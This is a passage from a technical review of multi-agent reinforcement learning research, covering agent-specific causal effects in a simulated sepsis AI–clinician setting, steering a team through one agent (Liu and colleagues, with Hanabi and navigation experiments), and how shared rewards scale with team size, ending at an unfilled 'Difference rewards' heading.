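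An agent can also gain by publicly committing to a policy. Mishra and colleagues describe a game in which one action is better for the leader whatever the follower does. The leader earns 2 in the only equilibrium. If it commits to its other action before the follower chooses, the follower's best reply changes and the leader earns 3. This commitment is an intervention on the leader's decision rule, and it works only if the follower sees it. A's move from Speed–Speed to Space has the same structure. A loses 1 point if it switches secretly but gains 8 if it commits publicly and B responds.

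### How much of the effect runs through teammates?

The effect of +8 combines the effect of A's new choice with that of B's response. Triantafyllou and colleagues developed a way to isolate the part of an effect that passes through chosen agents in a task with many steps. All the agents keep their policies, so the method analyses effects that arise after the policies are set.

Their main example is the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to an infection. At each step, an AI system recommends a treatment and a clinician either accepts it or replaces it with another. Suppose the AI recommended treatment C and the patient died, but a model predicts that the patient would have survived if the AI had recommended treatment E. The clinician might have rejected E and chosen something else that worked, so this prediction doesn't show that E is a better treatment.

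To measure the part of the effect that runs through the clinician, Triantafyllou and colleagues compare three hypothetical worlds. In the original world, the AI recommends C. In the alternative world, it recommends E and everyone responds as usual. In the mixed world, the AI's recommendation is still C, but the clinician takes the actions from the alternative world. The AI takes its later actions from the original world. The clinician-specific effect on an outcome y is

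P(y in the mixed world) − P(y in the original world).

The same definition works for any group of agents. Members of the group act as they would in the alternative world, and all other agents act as they do in the original world.

Suppose that in the warehouse game A moves first and B copies it. In the original world both choose Speed and the team gets 10. In the alternative world both choose Space and the team gets 18, so the total effect is +8. In the mixed world A stays on Speed while B chooses Space, and the team gets 9. The effect that runs through B is 9 − 10 = −1. B's response helps only in combination with A's new choice, so a small or negative agent-specific effect does not mean that the agent's response was unimportant.

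### Why path-specific effects are not enough

Statisticians already used path-specific effects to separate the routes by which a cause acts. A path-specific effect measures the influence along selected arrows of a causal diagram while the other arrows carry the original values. With one treatment step, this correctly isolates the clinician's response. The clinician sees recommendation E, but the patient's outcome depends on recommendation C and the clinician's action.

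The path-specific effect can give the wrong answer over several steps. Its natural extension to several steps keeps the AI's later recommendations at their original values and prevents recommendation E from affecting the patient directly. Suppose a clinician ignores the recommendations and takes over whenever the patient is in a critical condition. E cannot change the patient's condition in this calculation, so the clinician never has a reason to act differently, and the path-specific effect is always zero. But if the AI had recommended E, the patient's condition might have changed and led the clinician to take over.

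Allowing E to affect the patient's next condition solves that problem, but the measure can then be positive even if the clinician never overrides the AI, because it includes some of the treatment's direct benefit. The agent-specific effect avoids both errors by taking the clinician's actions from a world in which everything responds to E and the outcome from a world in which the AI's own actions have not changed. A clinician who never overrides the AI does the same thing in both worlds, so the effect is zero. Ordinary path-specific effects compare only two worlds and cannot express this combination.

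### The assumption needed to estimate it

Even unlimited data on treatments and outcomes would not determine these effects without a further assumption. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove this for the average effect whenever the outcome comes more than one step after the action, and they note that experimental data would not solve the problem.

A simple case with one treatment shows why. Suppose that 30% of patients recover with treatment C and 60% with treatment E. These rates don't determine the probability that a patient who did not recover with C would have recovered with E. If everyone who recovers with C would also recover with E, an extra 30% of all patients recover with E, out of the 70% for whom C fails, so the probability is 3/7, or about 43%. At the other extreme, no one who recovers with C would recover with E. The 60% who recover with E are then all among the 70% for whom C fails,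 so the probability is 6/7, or about 86%.

Triantafyllou and colleagues choose between such possibilities by assuming noise monotonicity. Each variable in their model depends on its causes and on a random number, the noise. The variable's possible values are ordered, and with the causes held fixed, increasing the noise never produces a lower value. In the example, the noise acts like a patient's luck. A patient lucky enough to recover with the weaker treatment would also recover with the stronger one, so the answer is 43%.

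Under this assumption, the counterfactual effect can be calculated from ordinary data and the chosen orders. However, the assumption cannot be tested with such data, because a model that satisfies it can reproduce the behaviour of any such multi-agent process, as Triantafyllou and colleagues prove. The order is natural for outcomes like death and survival but much less obvious for a choice among several treatments, and different orders can give different answers.

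They tested how errors in the estimated policies and in the assumed order of possible moves affect the results, using an artificial task whose true causal model they knew. Six agents move through a network and try to finish with two agents at each of three end points. From 500 failed attempts, they selected 854 alternative actions that would have raised the probability of success by at least 0.75. The results were still fairly accurate when the estimates of the agents' policies were moderately wrong, with the probability of a random move off by up to 0.05. Using the wrong order for the possible moves could cause large errors, although completely reversing the correct order caused relatively small ones.

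### The sepsis experiments

In the sepsis simulator, a treatment is any combination of antibiotics, vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and mechanical ventilation, which gives eight options. Treatment succeeds if the patient survives 20 rounds or leaves hospital earlier. To give the clinician reasons to disagree with the AI, the researchers trained the AI on a slightly different version of the simulator, in which antibiotics worked better and vasopressors worse. They also varied how much the simulated clinician trusted the AI, from never accepting its recommendations to always accepting them.

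For each level of trust, they generated 100 cases in which treatment failed and looked for single alternative actions that would probably have prevented the failure. They kept 9,197 alternative actions with a total counterfactual effect of at least 0.8. At a trust level of 0.6, nearly 40% of the AI's alternative actions also had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. In these cases, the clinician's changed actions would have produced most of the improvement even if the AI's recommendations had stayed the same.

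The average clinician-specific effect fell as trust rose, and reached zero when the clinician accepted every AI recommendation. The effect through the AI rose with trust, because the AI then made more of the decisions that reached the patient. Path-specific effects showed a weaker pattern for the clinician and were still positive when the clinician accepted every recommendation, which is the error described above.

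The true causal model was unknown in this experiment, so the results depend on an assumed order of values. Triantafyllou and colleagues repeated the analysis with five other randomly chosen sets of orders and found the results fairly robust. But the patients and the clinician were both simulated. The 40% also applies only to actions that would have had a very large effect in failed cases, so it does not estimate how often a typical recommendation works through the clinician.

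The clinician's level of trust also stays fixed within each analysis. If a hospital installed a different AI, clinicians might learn to accept more or fewer of its recommendations. Predicting the result would require estimating the pre-policy effect, and therefore knowing how clinicians change their policies.

### Dividing the whole effect

An agent-specific effect measures only one causal path. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) later divides the total effect into a part that runs through all the agents' subsequent actions and a part that runs through the environment's state.

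It might seem that one could measure each part separately and add them. The copying version of the warehouse game shows why this fails. If only B's response changes, the effect is −1. If only A's choice changes, the effect is also −1. Their sum is −2, but the total effect is +8. The new formula measures the environment's part after the agents have already responded:

total effect = effect through the agents − reverse state effect.

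The reverse state effect is how much the outcome would change if the later actions stayed as they are in the alternative world, but the environment responded as if the original change had not been made. In the warehouse game, B stays on Space while A's choice goes back to Speed, which lowers the team's reward from 18 to 9. The reverse state effect is therefore −9, and the formula gives −1 − (−9) = +8.

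In one simulated sepsis case, the clinician accepted the AI's recommendation of antibiotics and ventilation at step 10, and the treatment later failed. If the clinician had given antibiotics and vasopressors instead, the probability of success would have been 82%. About 45.6% of this improvement (0.374) comes from how the AI and the clinician would have acted afterwards, and the other 54.4% (0.446) comes from the change in the patient's condition.

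The effect through the agents then has to be divided among them. Their agent-specific effects do not generally add up to this total. In a test with 8,728 alternative actions, the discrepancy was as large as 95%. The researchers therefore use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result. It adds the agents to the group one at a time, records how much each one changes the group's effect, and averages over all possible orders. The resulting shares always add up to the total effect through the agents.

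Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest using these shares to assign blame. A clinician might reasonably be expected to predict how a treatment affects a patient, but not how an unfamiliar AI will respond to it. In the example, leaving out the AI's share would give the clinician 73.5% of the blame for the decision at step 10. Choosing to leave it out is a moral judgement about what the clinician should have foreseen, and the calculation only supplies the percentages.

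The shares can also be surprising when one agent instructs another. In a second experiment, a language model told two simulated workers which objects to collect and where to deliver them. The researchers made one worker pick up a green object instead of a pink one. The language model responded by sending that worker to a different delivery point, and the worker acted on the instruction, but the worker received the entire share of the effect and the language model received none. Only the workers could act on the environment directly, so once the calculation had fixed the worker's movements, changing the instruction made no further difference.

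## Does maximising the team reward maximise the effect of an intervention?

In the warehouse game, firm B's response changes the effect of moving firm A to Space from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 8. Liu and colleagues designed a method around such responses. They train an intervention on the targeted agent to maximise the team's total utility, and argue that this maximises the intervention's causal effect. The argument works in some games, including one version of the warehouse game, but it doesn't show that the agents need to share a reward.

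### Steering a team through one agent

A designer often cannot guide every agent. For example, nobody can send separate instructions to all the vehicles at a busy junction, but one vehicle that yields predictably may help the others to coordinate. Liu and colleagues want to use such an agent to choose between equilibria, because a team may have several equally good ways of doing its task and the designer may prefer one of them for some other reason.

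Pre-strategy intervention, the paper's name for the pre-policy intervention of Hammond and colleagues, adds a new decision just before the targeted agent's own. A rule called the pre-policy takes what the agent observes and a guidance signal representing the designer's extra goal, and produces an additional input for the agent's policy. In the experiments, the pre-policy is a small neural network, and the guidance signal is the shaping reward that the agent earned at the previous step. The agent can ignore the guidance, so the designer also adds the shaping reward to the agent's task reward.

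The total utility is

U_tot = U_task + U_sec,

where U_task is the utility of the team's task and U_sec is the utility of the extra goal, which belongs only to the targeted agent.

### From causal effect to shared reward

Let u* be the total utility that the designer wants to reach and σ the behaviour of the pre-policy. The causal effect of the intervention is

P(U_tot = u* | do(σ)) − P(U_tot = u*).

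Each probability is an average over the equilibria that the team might reach. If π stands for one of these equilibria, the first probability is

Σ_π P(U_tot = u* | π) P(π | do(σ)).

In this formula, the intervention changes how likely the team is to reach each equilibrium, but not what the team gets once it is there.

The probability that U_tot equals u* without the intervention is the same whichever intervention the designer picks, so the designer only needs to maximise the probability with the intervention. Estimating that probability requires observing U_tot. In a cooperative team, the learning algorithm already observes a total, because every agent receives it as a reward. Liu and colleagues conclude that maximising the causal effect "directly aligns with the use of a shared team reward".

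If this is right, an ordinary learning algorithm needs no special causal calculations. The designer also does not need to know the baseline, which is what would have happened with no bonus. If one bonus leads to u* in 90% of runs and another in 70%, the first has the larger effect whatever the baseline is.

### A bonus that makes Space the best choice

Suppose both warehouse firms receive the team sum, and A also receives a bonus b for choosing Space. If B chooses Space, A gets 18 + b from Space and 9 from Speed. If B chooses Speed, A gets 9 + b from Space and 10 from Speed. When b is above 1, Space is A's best choice whatever B does. B's best reply to Space is Space, so Space–Space is the only equilibrium.

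Suppose also that without the bonus, the firms reach each of the two matching equilibria half the time. The bonus then raises the probability of a team sum of 18 from 0.5 to 1, so its causal effect is 0.5. The average team sum rises from 14 to 18.

The bonus must be counted in the same way with and without the intervention. With a bonus of 2, the total utility at Space–Space is 20. Without the intervention, the average total utility is 15 if A's choices of Space still count for 2 extra points. The effect is then 5 points, of which 4 come from the task. Comparing 20 with 14, the average without the bonus, would give 6, because it would count the whole bonus as an improvement.

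The baseline of one half is an assumption. The payoffs determine which equilibria exist, but the probability of reaching each one depends on where the agents start and how they learn. Hammond and colleagues avoid this problem by asking what is true in every equilibrium. The lowest average team sum in any equilibrium is 9.9 without the bonus and 18 with it, so the bonus also helps by this standard.

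The bonus needed depends on the size of the reward. If the team sum is divided equally, as Wang and colleagues describe, A receives half of it, and a bonus above 0.5 is enough.

### Expected reward and the chance of the best outcome

The causal effect in the formula concerns the probability of one outcome, but the learning algorithms maximise the expected total reward. Suppose one intervention gives the team a reward of 10 or 0 with equal probability, another gives it 9 for certain, and u* is 10. The risky intervention reaches u* half the time and the safe one never does, but their expected rewards are 5 and 9, so training would favour the safe one.

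The two aims agree when there are only two possible outcomes. If the team gets a high reward h with probability p and a low reward l otherwise, the expected reward is l + (h − l)p, which rises with p. They also agree on the best policy if some policy always reaches the highest possible total, as Space–Space does in the warehouse game.

Even then, they can rank the other policies differently. If each firm chooses Space with probability 0.1, the team gets the best reward, 18, in 1% of rounds and averages 9.9. If both always choose Speed, the team never gets 18 but averages 10. An algorithm that compared only these two policies by average reward would choose Speed–Speed.

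Liu and colleagues test their method on the card game Hanabi, where luck prevents any policy from getting the perfect score of 25 every time. A team that loses all its lives scores 0, so a riskier policy could reach 25 more often but score less on average. In their other task, a navigation game, the reward depends on distances, which vary continuously. The probability that the total equals any exact number is therefore normally zero, and the formula gives every intervention an effect of zero. A designer would have to aim for a total of at least u* instead.

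Defining the causal effect as the change in the expected total removes the mismatch, because ordinary training aims to maximise the expected total. Alternatively, the designer could keep the definition based on the probability of reaching u* and give the agents a reward of 1 for reaching u* and 0 otherwise. The expected value of that reward is the probability of reaching u*, but the agents would learn nothing from coming close.

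To connect the formula to training, Liu and colleagues turn it into the probability that the agents are in a particular equilibrium, given the intervention and that the team got u*. Maximising this probability is not the same as maximising the effect, because it can be high even when the intervention rarely leads to that equilibrium. Suppose an intervention leads the firms to Space–Space in 1% of runs and to Speed–Speed in the rest. Given a team sum of 18, the probability that the firms are at Space–Space is still 1, the same as if the intervention worked every time. The probability therefore identifies the equilibrium that the designer wants, but not the intervention most likely to lead to it.

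### Observing the total without sharing it

Someone must observe the total utility to measure the effect, but the agents do not all need to receive it as a reward. An outsider could add up the two firms' payoffs and calculate the effect of an intervention while each firm learned only from its own payoff.

The intervention can also work with individual payoffs. If B is on Speed, A earns 3 from Space and 5 from Speed, so a bonus above 2 for choosing Space makes it A's best choice whatever B does. B then does best by choosing Space too, because it earns 9 instead of 6. If the firms would otherwise reach each matching equilibrium half the time, the probability of a team sum of 18 again rises from 0.5 to 1. Liu and colleagues use these separate payoffs in their account of the warehouse example.

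Sharing the reward matters more if a teammate can profit by not cooperating. In the variant where a firm alone on Speed earns 12, individual payoffs lead both firms to choose Speed, and the team sum is 10. If an intervention fixes A's choice at Space, B stays on Speed to earn 12, and the sum rises only to 15. If the firms instead share the sum, B also chooses Space, and the sum is 18.

But under the shared reward, both firms choose Space even without an intervention. Fixing A's choice then has an effect of 0, compared with +5 under individual payoffs. The team therefore does better under the shared reward, even though the intervention has less effect.

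Liu and colleagues leave out a baseline that is constant only while the reward scheme and the learning algorithm stay the same. A designer can ignore this baseline when comparing two interventions under one reward scheme, but not when comparing two reward schemes. So the argument supports maximising the total team reward under a given scheme, but does not show that a shared reward produces the largest causal effect.

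### When only the targeted agent has the second goal

The agents' rewards are not identical in Liu and colleagues' method, since only the targeted agent receives U_sec. In the main text, they assign the extra goal to the targeted agent alone, but in the appendix on Markov games they write that the agents share the total utility as a team reward. They also write, in the appendix on implementation, that the combined reward "guides the learning of the entire system", though "entire system" may refer only to the several networks inside the targeted agent, which they train together.

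In the warehouse game, giving A's bonus to B as well would not change B's decisions, because the bonus depends only on A's choice and would add the same amount to both of B's options. But sharing the bonus would matter if teammates could affect it. In one of the navigation experiments, the targeted agent's bonus grows as it gets closer to the landmark farthest from its teammates. Teammates who shared this bonus could increase it by staying away from whichever landmark the targeted agent was near, even if that did not help the task.

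Liu and colleagues assume that the extra goal does not conflict with the task. The preferred equilibrium must be one of several that achieve the highest possible task utility, so the extra goal only breaks a tie. For example, two robots that meet in a corridor can both pass on the left or both on the right, and either serves the task equally well. The warehouse game does not fit this assumption, because its equilibria have different values and the bonus moves the firms from a worse one to a better one. If the goals conflict, a large enough bonus can lead the targeted agent to sacrifice the task.

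Agents with different extra goals can still reach the team's optimum. *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains a one-step game in which each of two agents chooses the average value of its action. The team's return is highest, at −1.5, when the averages are 0.5 and −0.5. Two extra objectives favour actions near +1 and −1. With suitable weights that differ between the agents, both agents settle on the team's optimum. If they have to use the same weights, the best return they can settle on is 1/16 lower. The example doesn't show an advantage over a plain shared reward, because no scheme can do better than the optimum.

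### What the existence proof covers

Liu and colleagues write that their method can provably reach the composite goal of completing the task and achieving the extra outcome. They support this with a weaker proposition, that some intervention does not lower the probability of u* and that some intervention maximises the causal effect.

The proof that some intervention does no harm uses an empty one, which leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged. Its effect is zero, so this part of the proof does not show that intervening helps. For example, if the firms already choose Space–Space every time, the empty intervention is as good as any other.

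The proof that a best intervention exists assumes that the possible pre-strategies form a closed and bounded set and that the probability of u* is upper semicontinuous. Upper semicontinuity means that the probability at any point is at least as high as any value it approaches near that point. The extreme value theorem then guarantees that the probability reaches a maximum on the set.

Liu and colleagues use this weaker condition instead of ordinary continuity because best replies can change suddenly. In rock, paper, scissors, a player who chooses rock slightly less often than the other two moves gives the opponent a reason to stop playing paper altogether. Similarly, in the warehouse game under the shared sum, B switches from Speed to Space once A's probability of choosing Space passes 0.1. At exactly 0.1, B is indifferent, and the condition holds for a team sum of 18 only if B then chooses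 Space.

Even if a best intervention exists, training may not find it. Suppose the two agents in the climbing game have settled on the equilibrium worth 7. The best intervention commits A to a0, because B's best reply is b0 and the team then gets 11. But until B adapts, the team gets −30 each time A plays a0, so a pre-policy that learns from the observed reward would move away from a0. A bonus for a0 would have to exceed 37, the difference between −30 and 7, to make a0 the best choice for A whatever B does.

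### Relevance graphs and independent learners

Liu and colleagues also argue that steering one agent makes independent learning more reliable. Their argument uses relevance graphs, in which an arrow from B's decision to A's means that A needs to know B's decision rule to find its own best rule.

Koller and Milch (2001), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, showed how to find the arrows from the influence diagram alone. To test whether B's decision rule is relevant to A's decision, one adds an imaginary cause of B's decision to the diagram and checks whether that cause could carry any information about A's payoff, given A's choice and what A knew when choosing. If it could, B's decision rule is relevant to A's decision.

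If the graph has no loops, one can split the game into smaller games and solve them one after another, but decisions in a loop need to be solved together. Liu and colleagues liken solving decisions separately to independent learning, and solving them together to centralised training. They find a loop when a team learns without guidance, but none when a coordinator guides every agent or only the targeted agent. They therefore predict that with guidance, independent learners should be able to reach an equilibrium.

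However, a bonus alone does not remove the loop in the warehouse game. B's choice still affects A's payoff, so B's rule remains relevant to A under Koller and Milch's test. A can ignore B's rule only if the bonus is above 1, and the relevance graph cannot show whether it is, because bonuses of 0.5 and 2 have the same diagram. The loop disappears if the intervention fixes A's rule, but a bonus and an extra input do not guarantee that the rule is fixed. Solving the game in order also requires settling A's rule before B looks for a reply, whereas the agents in the experiments learn at the same time.

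### The two test tasks

The navigation task is a variant of *Simple Spread*, the landmark-covering game. The targeted agent's shaping reward is the negative of its distance to one landmark. In one version of this reward, the designer picks the landmark in advance. In another, it is the landmark with the greatest distance to the nearer of the two teammates.

In Hanabi, players see their teammates' cards but not their own, and they spend shared tokens to give hints. Good teams rely on conventions, so the researchers penalise the targeted agent for breaking one. The "5 Save" convention protects the 5s, because each suit has only one. The agent loses 1 point if a teammate holds a 5 that nobody has hinted at and the agent hints at something else. Under "The Chop", the agent should discard a particular unhinted card, so that its discards are predictable. It loses 2 points for discarding a different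 card and 1 point for discarding when all its cards have hints.

The extra reward had little weight in Hanabi, where the "intrinsic reward ratio" was set between 0.02 and 0.035. If this ratio multiplies the penalty, the agent loses at most 0.035 points for breaking "5 Save", while the team gains 1 point for each card played successfully. A penalty this small could decide between otherwise equally good actions but would rarely outweigh the task reward, which fits the assumption that the goals do not conflict.

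Conflict is more likely in the navigation task, because the landmarks start in random positions and the one that the designer picked may be far from the targeted agent and next to a teammate. Even so, Liu and colleagues found that the bonus improved the team's performance. They suggest that it made the targeted agent's movements predictable, so the teammates could more easily divide up the remaining landmarks. Without the bonus, the agents did not learn to favour the fixed landmark, but they increasingly moved towards the landmark farthest from their teammates, so this second goal probably overlaps with the task.

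### Why the effect requires a control run

When all the agents learn together, the team's reward usually rises during training even without an intervention. Suppose that 81% of runs in the warehouse game would end at Space–Space without a bonus, and 100% with one. Every run with the bonus ends with a team sum of 18, but the bonus raises the probability of that sum by only 0.19. The designer can ignore the baseline when choosing an intervention, but needs it to know how much the intervention achieved.

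Measuring the baseline requires control runs with the same algorithm and the same amount of training but no intervention. Liu and colleagues include these runs and also test a version that keeps the extra reward but removes the pre-policy network. They run each experiment with five random seeds and report the results as learning curves with 95% confidence intervals instead of tables of scores.

In both tasks, teams with the extra reward, with or without the pre-policy network, did better than the control teams. Both versions also achieved the extra goal, but the version with the network did better at the main task. Liu and colleagues conclude that the pre-policy helps the targeted agent pursue the extra goal without forgetting the main task. However, they did not test the network without the extra reward, so some of its advantage could come from having a larger network.

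The comparison with control teams also depends heavily on how the control agents learn. Liu and colleagues give each agent its own network because they want the training signal to reach only the targeted agent. Their method generally beat control teams with separate networks by a wide margin, although the gap was smaller for one independent-learning algorithm, IPPO, when the extra goal was "The Chop". But control teams whose agents all shared one network often did about as well as the new method, so a designer who can let the agents share a network may get similar task performance without an intervention. The method is more useful when the agents cannot share a network, which Liu and colleagues consider more realistic.

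These curves are evidence about the average reward under the whole training method, after all the agents have adapted. They do not show the probability of reaching a particular total u*. They also cannot show that a shared reward was necessary, because the agents received the shared task reward in every condition.

### Independent learners and Hanabi conventions

In the navigation task, independent Q-learners using the new method did about as well as agents trained with value decomposition, a centralised method. In Hanabi, independent learners using the method matched or beat centralised training. The relevance-graph analysis predicts these results, but there is another possible explanation. The distance bonus gives the targeted agent feedback on its own movements at every step, which could make learning easier even if the relevance graph still has a loop.

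Liu and colleagues treat each Hanabi convention as a preferred equilibrium. The targeted agent earned a high and stable convention reward with their method, and they take this as strong evidence that the team had reached that equilibrium. But the reward only measures how closely one agent follows the convention. To show that the team is in an equilibrium, one would have to check that no agent could do better by changing its policy alone. The control teams' low convention rewards also do not show that those teams were stuck in a worse equilibrium, because they might have used a different convention. Their lower game scores are better evidence that they coordinated less well.

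### Steering one agent or all of them

To test whether it is better to steer one agent, the researchers also applied the pre-policy to every agent. In two-player Hanabi, the teams' scores were similar, but the targeted agent followed the convention more closely than the average agent did when all were steered. Liu and colleagues suggest that agents with the same extra goal may duplicate or obstruct each other's efforts. For example, two players do not both need to hint at the same card. The comparison does not show that steering one agent makes the whole team follow the convention more closely, because only the targeted agent's behaviour is counted when one agent is steered.

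In four-player Hanabi, steering one agent led to significantly higher game scores than steering all of them or none. The researchers tested this with only one base algorithm.

They also compared their method with two earlier methods, LIIR and LAIES, which add extra rewards for all the agents. Their method generally scored higher, but its goal was a useful convention that human players had already worked out, and LIIR and LAIES had no such goal. The comparison therefore does not separate the benefit of steering only one agent from the benefit of human knowledge.

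The choice of which agent to steer had a modest effect. In a version of the navigation task, one agent moved five times as fast as the other two. Steering one of the slower agents improved the team's final reward more than steering the fast one. Liu and colleagues explain that the two slower agents had the most trouble coordinating with each other, so making one of them more predictable helped most. They chose the targeted agent by hand in all the experiments and leave a method for choosing it to future work.

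### Noisy observations

The researchers also added random errors to the agents' beliefs about their cards in Hanabi, using "The Chop" as the extra goal.

| When the noise was present | Noise scale | Game score | Following the convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | 0.2 | Generally above the control teams | Still effective |
| Training only | 0.05 | Above the control teams | About the same as control teams with separate networks |
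| Testing only | 0.02 | About the same as control teams with a shared network | No significant advantage over control teams with separate networks |

The method coped with a large amount of noise if the agents had trained with it, but a tenth as much noise removed most of the method's advantages if they had trained without any. This matters for real robots, whose sensors may be less accurate in use than in training.

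When there was noise only during training, the targeted agent did not follow the convention much more than an ordinary agent, but the team still scored higher. The method therefore probably did not raise the score by making the agent follow the convention more closely. The extra network or some other change in the agent's behaviour may have helped instead.

### Later research on steering

Liu and colleagues posted four versions of their paper between 20 October and 5 November 2025 and published it at NeurIPS. As of December 2026, it seems to have received no direct reply or follow-up, though other researchers have studied similar problems.

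A single agent may not be able to steer a large team. *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (2026) describes a planner who wants a population of learning agents to settle on the better of two equilibria. The planner cannot change the payoffs or dictate actions, but can change how some agents respond to risk. If the agents' attitudes to risk already favour the better equilibrium, a large enough population settles on it without help. If they favour the worse one, the planner has to change a share of the agents that does not shrink towards zero as the population grows, so changing one agent would not be enough in a large population. The model differs from Liu and colleagues' training method, so it doesn't contradict their results for teams of two to four agents.

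*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026) describes a mediator who, instead of targeting one agent, guides every player with recommendations and payments towards the best equilibrium that such recommendations can support. The mediator sees how each round ended and divides the rounds into learning rounds and steering rounds. The players receive a signal that distinguishes the two, so they can respond differently in each. Liu and colleagues do not separate the two stages, because their pre-policy learns to steer while the teammates are still learning to play.

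## What does a shared reward tell an agent about its own effect?

Each agent in a team has to work out from the shared reward which of its own actions help. The average shared reward correctly reflects the effect of an agent's actions as long as its teammates' policies stay the same, but in a large team the agent may need a great many episodes to detect that effect.

### Random actions as an experiment

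A learning agent normally draws its action at random, with probabilities that its policy sets from what it has observed, o. Given o, the draw carries no further information about the environment or about the teammates' actions. The agent is in effect running a randomised trial on itself. If the data are fresh and the teammates keep their policies,

E[R | o, a] = E[R | o, do(a)].

In that case, the average reward when the agent chooses an action is the same as when the action is set from outside, so the difference between the observed averages for two actions is an unbiased estimate of the effect of choosing one instead of the other.

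The warehouse notice shows why the comparison must account for o. Suppose B always follows the notice, while A follows it on 90% of days and does the opposite on the other 10%, chosen at random. Across all days, the team averages 17.1 when A chooses Space and 9.9 when A chooses Speed, a difference of 7.2. But the effect of A choosing Space is +9 on "Space" days and −1 on "Speed" days. These two effects average 4, which is also the difference when an outsider sets A's choice.

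The comparison must hold constant everything the policy used. For an agent with a memory, that means its whole history, not just its latest observation. Each action must also have some chance of occurring. If A always followed the notice, it would never choose Space on a "Speed" day, so the data would not include the result of that choice. The agent's random draw must also be independent of its teammates' draws, which it would not be if all the agents used the same random numbers.

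Policy-gradient methods rely on this argument when they make an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. Bagnell and Ng, in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, cite an earlier result that policy-gradient learning for a team splits into a separate problem for each agent, in which the agent uses the global reward.

Because the teammates keep their policies, the comparison measures a post-policy effect, whether R covers one step or the rest of the episode.

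### Old data and changing teammates

Many algorithms store past episodes in a replay buffer and learn from them repeatedly. Suppose B chose Space in half of A's stored rounds and then switched to Speed for the other half, while A chose at random throughout. The average reward in the buffer is 13.5 when A chose Space and 9.5 when A chose Speed, so choosing Space has an apparent effect of +4. Its effect against B's current policy is −1, but the buffer average also includes rounds from B's old policy.

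Fresh data can also mislead an agent if its teammates change their behavior while it collects the data, which is the usual drawback of independent learning. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, point out that an agent with a partial view also receives "spurious" rewards for things teammates did out of its sight. With fixed teammates and fresh data, these rewards average out, so they add noise to the estimate but no bias.

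Data can become outdated even within one training step. *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) studies teams that act in a fixed order and update their policies one at a time from the same batch of episodes. Once the first agent has changed its policy, the batch no longer reflects how the team behaves. A standard correction, importance weighting, multiplies each record by the new probability of the recorded action divided by the old one. This removes the bias, but the ratios for several agents multiply together. If each ratio is independently 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, the average squared weight rises from 1.25 for one agent to about 9.3 for ten, and a few records dominate the estimate.

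### How noise grows with the team

Suppose each of 100 agents independently adds 0 or 1 to the team reward, with equal probability. Each agent contributes 0.25 of the total variance of 25, or 1%. To find out what its own action does, an agent has to detect a difference of 1 in a number whose standard deviation is about 5.

If the agent has chosen each action in half of n episodes, the standard error of the difference (its typical error) is

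2σ / √n,

where σ² = 99 × 0.25 = 24.75 is the variance that its teammates cause. For the effect of 1 to be two standard errors, the standard error must be 0.5, which takes 396 episodes. With N agents the number is 4(N − 1), so it grows in proportion to the number of teammates. An agent that could see its own contribution would need only two episodes, one with each action.

All 100 agents can use the same 396 episodes. But an estimate this noisy has the wrong sign about 2% of the time, so on average about two agents would still prefer the worse action.

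Policy gradients have the same problem. In *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2026), the variance of agent i's gradient estimate is approximately

σ²_self + (N − 1) σ²_others.

The first term comes from the agent's own exploration and the second from its teammates' random actions. Keeping the error constant as the team grows therefore requires larger batches.

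A shared reward can be hard to learn from even when the gradient has low variance. An appendix to *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) analyses a simple team in which each agent has two actions. As the number of agents grows, the probability that a single-sample gradient step goes in the right direction falls exponentially, even though the variance of the gradient also falls. This can happen when rewards are rare. If a team of ten earns a reward only when all of them choose 1, and each chooses by tossing a coin, it earns the reward about once in 1,024 episodes. The agents learn nothing from the other episodes because the reward is always zero, although this also means those episodes add no noise.

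### What a central learner can do

An agent needs 396 episodes in the example above because it compares only its own actions. A central learner that sees every agent's actions can treat each episode as an equation. With 101 suitably varied episodes, it can solve for the contributions of all 100 agents and a constant.

Bagnell and Ng proved that even a central learner needs more episodes as the team grows if it sees only the global reward. In their hard case, each of n agents has one right action, worth 1, and one wrong action, worth 0, and the learner sees only the average. The average can take n + 1 values, so m trials can produce at most (n + 1)ᵐ different sequences of rewards. A deterministic learner cannot arrive at more different policies than that, although there are 2ⁿ possible right answers. To get close to the best policy in every such case, it needs at least

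(0.32n + log(1/4)) / log(n + 1)

trials. With 100,000 traffic lights, that is about 2,780. If the learner also sees each agent's local reward, and each agent directly affects only a limited number of neighbours, the number of trials can grow as slowly as log n.

Bagnell and Ng also tested local rewards in a network of computers, where a failure makes neighbouring computers more likely to fail. Agents trained on local rewards learned much faster than those trained on the global reward. But they were not guaranteed to find the best policy for the whole network, because an agent that learns only from its own computer's reward gets no direct reward for protecting its neighbours.

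Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, compare a shared reward to stock options. The options give every employee a reason to help the company, but employees of a large company can hardly see how their own work affects the share price.

### Lazy agents

Sunehag and colleagues trained pairs of agents with a central learner that controlled both. In some tasks, one agent did all the work and the other became "lazy". Once the first agent had learned a useful policy, the second agent's exploration interfered with the first and lowered the team's reward, so the second agent learned to do little.

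In one example, a two-player football team receives a reward for each goal. If one player becomes the better scorer, the other learns to avoid shooting. If the better player scores with 30% of shots and the weaker one with 10%, each shot the weaker player takes in place of the better one lowers the team's expected goals by 0.2.

In this example, the shared reward correctly reflects the effect of the weaker player's shooting, given both players' current abilities. Less noise would only make the player stop shooting sooner. But if practice would raise the weaker player's success rate to 40%, the team would benefit from letting that player shoot now. The current reward does not include that future benefit.

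One remedy is to have both agents use the same network, so that whatever one learns is available to the other. Sunehag and colleagues call the resulting property agent invariance: swapping the agents' observations swaps their behaviour. It makes specialisation harder, so when a task needs different roles they add a label for each agent to its input. Learning a separate value for each agent, as in their additive decomposition, also helps. (Other researchers pay agents for influencing their teammates, which creates problems of its own.)

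### Difference rewards

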